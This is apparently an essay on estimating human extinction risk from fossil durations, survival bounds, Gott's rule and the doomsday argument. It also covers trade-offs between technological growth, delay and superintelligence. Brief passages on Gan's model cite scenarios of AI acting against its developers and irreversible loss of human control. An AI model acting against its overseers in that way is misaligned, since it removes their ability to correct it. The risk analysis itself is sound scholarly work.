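Converting a duration into a yearly risk assumes that the risk does not change as a species gets older. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed this in 1973 as the *law of constant extinction*. He claimed that among lineages in similar ecological conditions, the chance of dying out in the next period does not depend on how long a lineage has already existed. His explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species may become better adapted, but its competitors keep evolving too, so the advantage does not last. If the law applies to humans, 300,000 years of existence make us neither overdue for extinction nor safer than a new species.

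The usual way to test whether extinction risk changes with a species' age is to plot the share of species that survive to each age, as *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) explains. If the plot is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the risk is constant. If it is straight only when both axes are logarithmic, the risk falls with age. The even-toed ungulates, a group that includes pigs, deer and cattle, fit the constant-risk pattern. In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) found the same pattern for species in each of the six largest orders of fossil mammals. Earlier tests had mostly used genera or families instead of species.

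Hominins were an exception, since their extinction risk seemed to rise with the age of the species. Žliobaitė warns that the data are few and uncertain, and that researchers may have split hominin fossils into too many species. When she used a more conservative list of species, the pattern moved closer to that of other mammals. Even if the effect is real, it would have to be very large to matter for the coming century, because a risk ten times the hominin average would be only about 0.07% per century.

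Marine animals show the opposite pattern, with older genera more likely to survive an extinction event than younger ones. In the preprint *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) asked whether age itself makes a genus more likely to survive. They built a model in which every genus has a fixed toughness. At each extinction event, the model multiplies each genus's toughness by a random luck factor and removes the lowest-scoring genera until the number of extinctions matches the fossil record. Older genera in the model survive better because the fragile ones have already died out. The researchers adjusted only the size of the luck factor, and the model's survival rates for different ages correlated at 0.95 with the real ones. Allowing toughness to grow or shrink with age made almost no difference.

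Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that if each species in a mixed group has its own constant extinction risk, the group's average risk falls over time as the more vulnerable species die out. A long past is then evidence that a species is robust, even though surviving has not made it more robust. This helps to reconcile the marine results with Van Valen's law.

Age may also matter more in a crisis. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* found that age had no effect on insect extinctions in the stable periods before and after the mass extinction of about 252 million years ago, but that older lineages were much more likely to disappear during it. According to *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact*, older dinosaur species were at greater risk only in the dinosaurs' last ten million years. The review *Origins of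 Biodiversity* describes evidence for age effects in both directions and notes that part of the difficulty is how researchers define species and genera. A constant extinction rate thus seems reasonable for mammals in ordinary times, but it might be a poor guide when conditions change quickly.

### What 200,000 years of survival rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues began with the fact that humans have survived so far, rather than relying mainly on other species. They asked how high the natural risk of extinction could have been without making that survival too unlikely to believe.

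If the hazard rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). They set *t* at 200,000 years, about the age of anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have been about 10%. They conclude that a natural risk above 1 in 14,000 is almost impossible and one above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. A longer record gives lower limits:

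| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

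These figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A natural risk of one in a billion would fit the record even better. The 10% figure is the chance that we would have survived this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000. It is not the chance that the risk exceeds that level, which also depends on how plausible different levels of risk were beforehand.

Unlike a list of asteroids, eruptions and exploding stars, the method covers dangers nobody has thought of, because our ancestors survived those too. It assumes that natural risks are no higher now than their past average. This seems safe for most of them, since a species of billions spread over every continent is harder to wipe out than a few scattered bands. The assumption is less certain for disease, because modern travel could carry a natural infection everywhere. The limit is still useful for disease, since anybody who thinks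 it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naturally killing everyone each year must explain how modern conditions multiplied the risk by at least 14.

The figure for the genus needs more caution than the others. Several species of *Homo* lived during those 2 million years, and the genus could survive the loss of all but one. It more or less did, since *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all disappeared. The survival of the genus therefore limits the risk to the whole group but is weaker evidence about the risk to a single species. Still, 1 in 870,000 is close to the yearly risk of about 1 in 890,000 that corresponds to the uncorrected median duration of 620,000 years in the hominin fossil record.

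Known hazards are also consistent with the limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the earth about once every 6 million years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. One recent estimate puts volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 17,000 years. That is more often than the 1 in 87,000 limit allows for extinction, but these eruptions evidently do not kill everybody. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

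### The objection from survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived can study its own record of survival. If a thousand human-like species had arisen and 999 had died out early, the members of the last one would still find an unbroken record, however dangerous their past had been. Perhaps humans had to last for a very long time before they could do science and ask how likely they were to go extinct. If so, anyone able to ask would find a long record, and that record might not be evidence that the risk had been low.

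Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding a step to their model, in which a new species must reach "observerhood", the ability to study its own past. In one version, this happens by chance at a constant rate, as it might if language arose from a lucky mutation. In others, the chance rises over time, several steps must occur in a row, or observerhood takes a fixed length of time.

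In the constant-rate version, the bias is small. Even if observerhood is extremely slow to arise, the near-certain limit moves only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the 10% limit from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. This is because a high extinction risk would leave only species that became observers quickly. Suppose the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and observerhood normally takes a million years. Nearly all such species would die out first, and the few that became observers would have taken only about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would find a short past, whereas ours have found one of at least 200,000 years.

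The reply fails if no species can develop observers quickly. If this always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species with observers has a record at least that long, so the length of the record is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable is implausible. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who explains our past this way has to accept luck on that scale while denying that humans could, with comparable luck, have developed science early. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests that the timetable is not fixed.

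Their case is weaker against timetables that are only fairly rigid. They reject one version in which the chance of reaching observerhood is below one in a trillion in the first 10,000 years and about 1% in the first 100,000. The first probability seems far too low, but the second does not seem absurd for a species that took most of its history to invent farming. The durations of other mammal species also point to low natural risks, and they are better evidence because they are largely free of this bias. Whether a species of deer survived 20 million years ago, for example, had little effect on whether humans would exist to study it.

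### The record since 1945

The same method sets only a weak limit on risk when the record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. For example, an extinction risk of about 1 in 35 a year would have given humanity a 10% chance of surviving those 81 years. Survival since 1945 is therefore strong evidence only against risks higher than that, and a constant risk of 1 in 35 a year would make extinction within a century about 94% likely. By the stricter standard of a one-in-a-million chance of survival, the record excludes only risks above about 1 in 6 a year.

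The record also does little to distinguish between the estimates of yearly risk that people argue about. If the yearly risk has been 1 in 1,000 since 1945, the chance of surviving until now was 92%. If it has been 1 in 100, the chance was 44%. Our survival is evidence for the lower figure, but it only doubles the odds in its favour, so someone with good reasons for the higher figure could reasonably keep it. The record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI, and there is no record for technologies that nobody has built.

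Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore say that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They think technological risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are not a reason to doubt that judgement, because the technologies did not exist for nearly all of that time.

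### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last using only its age. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old. He reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is that observers should not assume they occupy a special position without evidence that they do.

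Suppose something has already lasted *A* years. If it ends within the next *t* years, the present moment falls later than the fraction *A*/(*A* + *t*) of its whole life. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that life, the chance of this is

*t*/(*A* + *t*).

If humanity is 300,000 years old, its chance of ending within the next millennium is 1,000/301,000, or about 0.3%. For the next century, the chance is about 0.03%. Humanity has an even chance of lasting at least another 300,000 years and a 9% chance of lasting at least another 3 million. Gott used an age of 200,000 years and concluded, with 95% confidence, that *Homo sapiens* will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

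The rule makes eventual extinction certain, because *t*/(*A* + *t*) approaches one as *t* grows. The risks in successive blocks of time, each as long as humanity's present age, are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so humanity's expected future is again infinite. Ord warns against relying on such averages, because they depend entirely on durations far beyond any evidence. The end of the sun, for example, could cut off the very long futures that make the average infinite, but it would hardly change the 0.3% risk for the next millennium.

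The physicist Carlton Caves has criticised Gott's rule in two papers. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, imagined someone who goes to the wrong house and finds a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explained the error. About half of all the things in progress at a given moment are in the first half of their lives, but this does not give each one an even chance of doubling its age, whatever that age is. Once the age is known, the prediction should depend on what was already known about how long such things last.

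Caves tried to make the point with a bet in 1999. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten. For each one, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. If Gott's rule applied to those dogs, he could have expected to win $3,000. Gott declined, saying that his rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott's reply is fair for the dogs, but he predicts humanity's future from its known age, which he refused to do for the old dogs.

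The rule is still useful because it can hold when people know nothing about how long a thing usually lasts. Ord shows that a very similar rule follows if the yearly risk is constant but unknown, and every value between zero and some maximum seemed equally likely at the start. Each year of survival then makes the higher values less likely, so the estimated risk falls even though the real risk stays the same. If the yearly risk is already known, as for a radioactive atom with a measured half-life, age does not change the estimate, and Gott accepts this.

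Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend a qualified version with the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. The visitor sees one that has been erupting for a few minutes and another that has been erupting for years, and would be much more surprised to see the second one stop. They were answering the philosopher Elliott Sober, who thinks that people without data on how long something lasts should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that this advice is little help when data are hard to get, and that people often have to make a judgement in the meantime.

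For human extinction, Sober's advice seems the better of the two, because biologists know roughly how long mammal and hominin species last, and this knowledge ought to replace an assumption of complete ignorance. In an interview for PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, Gott notes that his range fits these durations, since mammal species last about 2 million years on average. But the upper end of his range is about 1,500 times the lower end, so many other durations would have fitted too. The same applies to his predictions for 44 plays running in New York in 1993, of which 42 had closed by 2016, all within his limits. As Ord explains, estimates of this kind will be right about as often as their stated confidence implies, but they can still be much less accurate than estimates based on knowledge of the subject.

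### The doomsday argument

Gott's rule is sometimes called a doomsday argument, but that name more often refers to an argument by the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, which counts people instead of years. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the number who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you are a random member of that total, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the total is 200 billion and 1 in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. Since you are among them, according to the argument, the odds should shift by a factor of 1,000 in favour of the smaller total. If that total is right, and about 130 million people are born each year, the remaining 100 billion will be born within 800 years.

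Monton and Kierland point out that in Carter and Leslie's argument, people start with their own estimate of how long humanity will last and always revise it towards an earlier end, whereas Gott's rule replaces that estimate. Gott's rule could therefore reassure someone who had expected humanity to die out soon.

The best-known reply to Carter and Leslie is that you were more likely to exist if more people were going to live. In the example, the larger total gives 1,000 times as many chances of being born, which exactly cancels the shift. Many philosophers dislike this reply too, because it implies that people should favour theories with vast populations before looking at any other evidence. The dispute is unsettled, and both sides rely on an assumption about how a person's own existence should count as evidence, which no fossil or historical record could test.

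### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the group of cases used to calculate a base rate. For humans, it could be mammals, hominins or *Homo sapiens* alone. The yearly risks below come from the figures above. The last column assumes that these risks stay constant, except under Gott's rule.

| Reference class | Yearly risk | Risk over the next 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Species in general (De Vos and colleagues) | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
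| Mammals, lower fossil estimate | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.04% |
| Hominins, corrected median duration | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.07% |
| Mammals, higher fossil estimate | 1 in 560,000 | 0.18% |
| *Homo sapiens* by Gott's rule, at 300,000 years | 1 in 300,000, then falling | 0.33% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 10% limit from 200,000 years | At most 1 in 87,000 | At most 1.1% |

There are arguments for using almost any of these reference classes. Hominins are our closest relatives, but few of their species are known and experts disagree about how to divide them. Mammals provide far more cases, though most had small ranges and narrower diets than ours. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that humans may be safer from extinction than a typical mammal because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, though our large bodies and long generations might raise our risk slightly. Gott (1993)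 was interested in a narrower class, species that are self-conscious and can reason abstractly, think about the future and create art. *Homo sapiens* is the only known member. On that view, how long deer and rodent species lasted is not really evidence about how long we will last.

For natural risk, the choice of reference class matters little when planning for the next century. The five estimates differ by a factor of about 30, but the highest is only about 0.03% per century. It matters far more whether species that could not destroy themselves are the right reference class for humanity.

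Gott's rule gives very different results depending on what it is applied to. For *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old, it gives a 0.03% chance of an end within a century. For the nuclear age, which is 81 years old, it gives 100/181, or 55%. Both calculations are correct, but they are about different endings. The nuclear age could end in human extinction or because countries dismantled their weapons, and we can't use its age to divide the 55% between the two.

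## Risk with and without advanced technology

Technology can be to blame for a risk of extinction even if humanity will die out whatever happens, just as a poisoner is to blame for killing someone who would have died eventually. If asteroids, volcanoes or the ageing sun would kill everyone in the end, the probability of extinction over unlimited time is already one, and technology cannot raise it. Over a thousand years, however, the chances of extinction with and without technology can be very different.

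This reply doesn't refute a more careful version of the argument. Natural hazards do not go away by themselves, and people who gave up technology would have no means of removing them, so they would probably die out sooner than they need to. That could be true even if technology is by far the greater danger this century. But it is often unclear which world without technology the argument refers to.

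### Three worlds without technology

"Without technology" could mean a pre-industrial world, where people farm and hunt but have no weapons that could kill everyone. Such a world faces only natural risk, which is around one in a million a year, judging by fossils and our own survival. It is hard to see how people could return to that world and stay there unless something kept them from industrialising again. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but people would mostly relive the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century. The paper argues that if this happened enough times, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

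Freezing technology at today's level would keep today's dangers along with today's protections. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) puts the number of nuclear warheads in 2023 at about 12,500. A freeze would not remove them or the knowledge needed to modify pathogens. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society stands still if technology does. Its example is the movement against nuclear power, which delayed nuclear plants while demand for electricity kept growing, and so led to more burning of coal. The post describes the choice as a trade-off between two sets of risks and leaves open which set is worse.

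Nobody knows how high the extinction risk would be if technology stopped advancing. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. He reports one judgement that an engineered pathogen is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and Ord's much higher estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. Ord's figure presumably includes some risk from biotechnology that does not exist yet, which a freeze would rule out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's total risk at about 0.1% a year in their main example, to match a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007.

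The phrase can also mean forgoing one technology, such as advanced AI, while everything else continues to develop. Risk in this world includes human-made threats as well as natural ones, and it changes over time. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects it to rise as other powerful technologies appear, though vaccines, early-warning systems and treaties could lower it.

An argument against one of these worlds may fail against another. The long-run risk of extinction from an asteroid is a reason not to stay pre-industrial for millions of years, but it is a poor reason to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) this century instead of next. A world that waited would still have telescopes to find asteroids and rockets to deflect them.

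### How long the Earth will remain habitable

A species that never leaves the Earth cannot last as long as the sun. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and ÓhÉigeartaigh expects this to make the planet uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. Other limits probably come first. Kazumi Ozaki and Christopher Reinhard (2021) modelled the future chemistry of the atmosphere and found that oxygen would stay above 1% of its present level for about another 1.1 billion years. People need far more oxygen than that, so the air would become unbreathable sooner.

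Alexander Farnsworth and colleagues (2023) modelled the climate at a nearer date, about 250 million years from now, when the continents will probably have merged again. In their model, heat makes most of that land uninhabitable for mammals. The date is at least consistent with the timing of past supercontinents. According to *The supercontinent cycle and Earth's long-term climate*, they have formed and broken up at intervals of roughly half a billion years, and the most recent, Pangea, existed from about 325 to 200 million years ago.

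These limits would make almost no difference to a pre-industrial humanity. At an extinction risk of one in a million a year, its chance of lasting 250 million years is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. Even at one in 10 million a year, the chance is only about 1 in 72 billion. The limits matter only to people who have already made themselves very safe, and who might also be able to leave Earth.

Technology's clearest contribution so far concerns asteroids. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a resulting estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. The surveys lowered the estimated risk by showing that most of the large asteroids will miss Earth, but reducing the risk itself requires deflection. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody has tried this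 on an asteroid close in size to the ten-kilometre one that struck when the dinosaurs died out.

Other natural hazards are harder to prevent. Flood basalts, huge outpourings of lava that can last hundreds of thousands of years, occur about once every 20 to 30 million years and probably contributed to several mass extinctions. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts occur close enough to Earth to damage the ozone layer once every 250 to 500 million years. Nobody could stop either today, although stored food or settlements elsewhere might let some people survive. Technology can also make natural disasters worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that limits on extinction risk based on our ancestors' survival don't account for how fragile modern societies may be.

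### When the two risks cross

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year, and the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, nearly all of it from technology. In a simple model based on these estimates, humanity without technology faces the natural rate forever. With technology, it faces a one-off 1 in 6 chance of extinction and then, if it survives, an assumed risk of one in 10 million a year. Ord's 1 in 6 also covers catastrophes that leave survivors, so it is too high as an estimate of extinction, but it is adequate for an illustration.

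After *t* years, the chance of survival without technology is *e*^(−*t*/1,000,000). With technology, it is 5/6 × *e*^(−*t*/10,000,000).

| Horizon | Extinction risk without technology | Extinction risk with technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 100,000 years | 9.5% | 17.5% |
| 200,000 years | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| 1 million years | 63.2% | 24.6% |
| 10 million years | 99.995% | 69.3% |
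| Without end | 100% | 100% |

Technology multiplies the risk over the next thousand years by almost 170, but it cuts the risk over a million years by more than half. The risks with and without it are equal over about 203,000 years, and both eventually approach 100%. Humanity lasts an average of 8.3 million years with technology and one million without it, but the last row alone doesn't show this difference.

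If *p* is the one-off risk, *h*₀ the natural hazard rate and *h*₁ the later hazard rate with technology, the curves cross after

ln(1/(1 − *p*)) / (*h*₀ − *h*₁) years.

With a one-off risk of 1 in 6, making the later world perfectly safe would bring the crossing forward only to 182,000 years, because natural risk takes that long to add up to one chance in six. Lowering the one-off risk to 1% would make much more difference, with the curves crossing after about 11,000 years. The crossing would also come earlier if natural risk were higher. At 1 in 87,000 a year, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought natural risk was unlikely to exceed, the curves would cross after 16,000 years.

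The cumulative risks with and without advanced technology never cross if the later risk does not fall below the natural one. Suppose that the survivors of the transition also face a risk of one in a million a year, because new weapons add as much risk as deflecting asteroids removes. Humanity's chance of surviving to any later date is then five-sixths of what it would have been without the technology. If the later risk is higher than that, the fraction keeps falling. In both cases technology is not the safer choice at any horizon, although the gap between the two cumulative risks eventually closes as both approach 100%.

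The survival case for technology therefore depends on the model's assumption that future people will prevent most natural disasters without creating lasting dangers of similar size. If the later risk fell only slightly, to nine in 10 million a year, the odds of survival with technology would not overtake the odds without it for 1.8 million years, which is longer than most hominin species have lasted.

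Ord believes that technology causes nearly all of the present risk, but he gives two reasons not to abandon it. The first is that natural disasters would eventually destroy a humanity that had stopped developing. On his own figures, this reason is weak for horizons under about 200,000 years. The second is that giving up technology permanently would prevent humanity from achieving most of what it could. This is a judgement about what makes the future valuable, and it would hold even if the risk of extinction were always lower without technology. Neither reason is a strong argument against delaying technological development.

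### Risks of a state and risks of a transition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished *state risks* from *transition risks*, which he called step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid impact by 2040 is more likely than one by 2030. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and people face it once whether they move early or late. In the model above, the yearly risks are state risks and the 1 in 6 is a transition risk.

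Many technologies bring both state risk and transition risk. Building the first nuclear weapons was a transition, and some of the physicists involved wondered beforehand whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Living with the weapons ever since has been a state risk, which rises and falls with politics. AI may be similar. One source of danger in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is the use of a model of a given capability, which may act against its developers' intentions. Another is training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slowing development spreads the same advance over more months, which adds state risk and by itself leaves the transition risk unchanged. A pause stops the transition risk for as long as it lasts, but the existing models remain in use.

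### What a delay costs

A delay makes extinction less likely only if it reduces the transition risk by more than the state risk people face while they wait. If a pre-industrial humanity could put off the 1 in 6 transition risk for 1,000 years, it would have a 0.1% chance of dying out in the meantime. Only five-sixths of that chance adds to the total risk, because in the other sixth of cases the transition would have killed everyone anyway. The delay therefore makes extinction less likely if a thousand years of preparation reduces the transition risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

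People today can't delay the transition to advanced technology while facing only the natural rate of extinction risk, because weapons that add to that risk already exist. The table shows how many percentage points the transition risk must fall, from 1 in 6, to offset the risk incurred during delays at different levels of background risk.

| Yearly risk while waiting | 10-year delay | 100-year delay | 1,000-year delay |
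|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 8.8 | Impossible |

If the background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving a 1,000-year wait, compared with 83% if it goes ahead with the transition at once. Even if waiting removed the transition risk entirely, a wait of more than about 182 years would leave humanity less likely to survive than going ahead at once. A ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, even in the worst row. The background risk therefore matters much more for proposals to wait a millennium than for the pauses of a few years that people usually argue about.

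The same comparison gives a rule for when to stop waiting, which Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly risk of disaster in the meantime. Safety work may easily meet that test early on. Once people have solved the easier problems, progress slows and the yearly increase falls to the level of the background risk.

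Time alone does not make a transition safer, and nobody knows how much a year of research reduces the risk. Gan shows how much this matters using a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, proceeding at full speed carries a 75% probability of irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not mean extinction. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger about every 2.9 months. Meeting a strict limit on monthly risk would then take at least 17 months of research.

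Computing power keeps growing during a delay, so a laboratory that started a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. One such policy reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8% but loses 13% of the value of the laboratory's services over five years. The 75% and the rate of progress are both assumptions, so the result mainly shows that a delay of about a year could be very valuable if safety research is productive and the danger is high.

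### Whether faster growth is safer

In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Aschenbrenner argues the opposite, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The simplest model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows why. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity must pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.1% a year. If this takes 200 years, the cumulative risk is 18%. If growth is twice as fast, the stage takes 100 years and the risk is 9.5%. If technology stopped advancing during this stage, the risk would stay at 0.1% a year for ever, so catastrophe would eventually be certain.

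Faster growth reduces the eventual risk only if the dangerous stage ends. If more advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster growth may bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this and offer an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk would then rise before falling, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

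In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an additional dollar, the yearly risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. Risks that fall this slowly add up without limit, like the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, so catastrophe remains certain. If the value of a dollar falls by more than half, the risk eventually falls exponentially and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it falls by less than half, the risk levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic estimates that favour a fall of more than half, but these describe how people spend and save, which may not predict how governments treat rare disasters.

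In their main example, humanity's chance of long-run survival from the present is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so neither figure is a forecast. But the example suggests that a decade of extra progress would not change the odds much, even if the theory is right.

The argument weakens when risk comes from transitions. If every new technology carries a fixed risk, developing them faster leaves the total unchanged. If rushing makes each one more dangerous, faster growth increases the total. If there is no state risk, stopping development for good is the safest course, since people then never face the dangers of the remaining technologies. In a new version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) consider state and transition risk together and conclude that the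 rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) adds that any state risk, however small, makes the best rate positive.

A positive rate can still be lower than today's. The result is evidence against permanent stagnation, but it does not show that people should speed up growth. It also concerns growth in general, whereas most policy proposals target particular technologies. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a schedule that growth does not affect, so speeding up the dangerous technologies reduces the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. If technology there stopped advancing while the safety measures kept improving, the risk would fall towards zero and humanity might survive indefinitely. A freeze makes catastrophe certain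 only if nobody uses the extra time to reduce the remaining dangers.

The theory also assumes that governments respond sensibly as their citizens get richer. A commenter in the 2019 forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, a fear that does not fade with wealth. The nuclear arms race fits that objection fairly well, because the countries involved were growing richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a more pessimistic scenario for advanced AI, in which the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption. Extinction is certain in that scenario, and growth makes it happen sooner.

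### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that advanced technology leads to safety by default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and inventions are irreversible. In one example, he imagines that a nuclear explosion required only glass, a metal object and an electric current. Millions of people could then each have destroyed a city, and some of them would have done so.

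Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, countries cannot reliably stop small groups from causing mass destruction, and there is no reliable way to stop countries from causing it either. He therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance, though the same powers could help a totalitarian regime take permanent control. He does not regard a general halt to technology as a promising alternative.

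The hypothesis is weaker evidence about extinction than it may appear, because humanity could survive several events of the kind Bostrom counts as devastation. An event qualifies if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or halves global economic output for more than a decade.

Each draw from the urn is a transition risk. If each ball had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand draws, however fast or slowly it made them. Drawing more slowly would help if people used the time between draws to improve their defences. In the crossing-curves model, humanity takes the 1 in 6 gamble once and then the danger is over. If the urn never runs out of dangerous balls, the danger continues and the curves may never cross.

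### Counting the people alive today

The harm of delay considered so far is the risk that humanity dies out while waiting. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead counts the deaths of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who will die before long without the operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

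In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it succeeds, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and could expect about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, an immediate launch increases average life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Most of this comes from the assumed gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

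Bostrom also considers delaying the launch, rather than only launching now or never. In most of his cases the best delay is no more than a few years. Launching early makes sense if safety progress is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. Better medicine would make a longer wait reasonable. He suggests that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years.

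The gap between his recommendations and those based on extinction risk comes largely from the death rate. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a risk of death of about 1 in 40 a year. If the launch risk is 1 in 6, a year's delay is worthwhile in his simple model only if it reduces that risk by about 2 percentage points. If the aim is to prevent human extinction and the background risk is the natural one, a reduction of about 0.00008 percentage points is enough, roughly 25,000 times less. People may therefore agree about every probability and still disagree about pausing AI because they differ about whose deaths to count.

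Bostrom's analysis counts only people who already exist, so it treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best for someone who also cares about future people, provided the delays reduce existential risk. In the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to include that perspective but put it off to keep the paper from growing even longer. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development towards less careful countries or letting computing power build up until there is a sudden and more dangerous advance.

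A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery comparison as a general case for speed and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the paper's moral view correct all things considered, only that it might form part of a more plausible one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose life expectancy Bostrom wants to raise, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

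## What high long-run risk does to the value of reducing risk now

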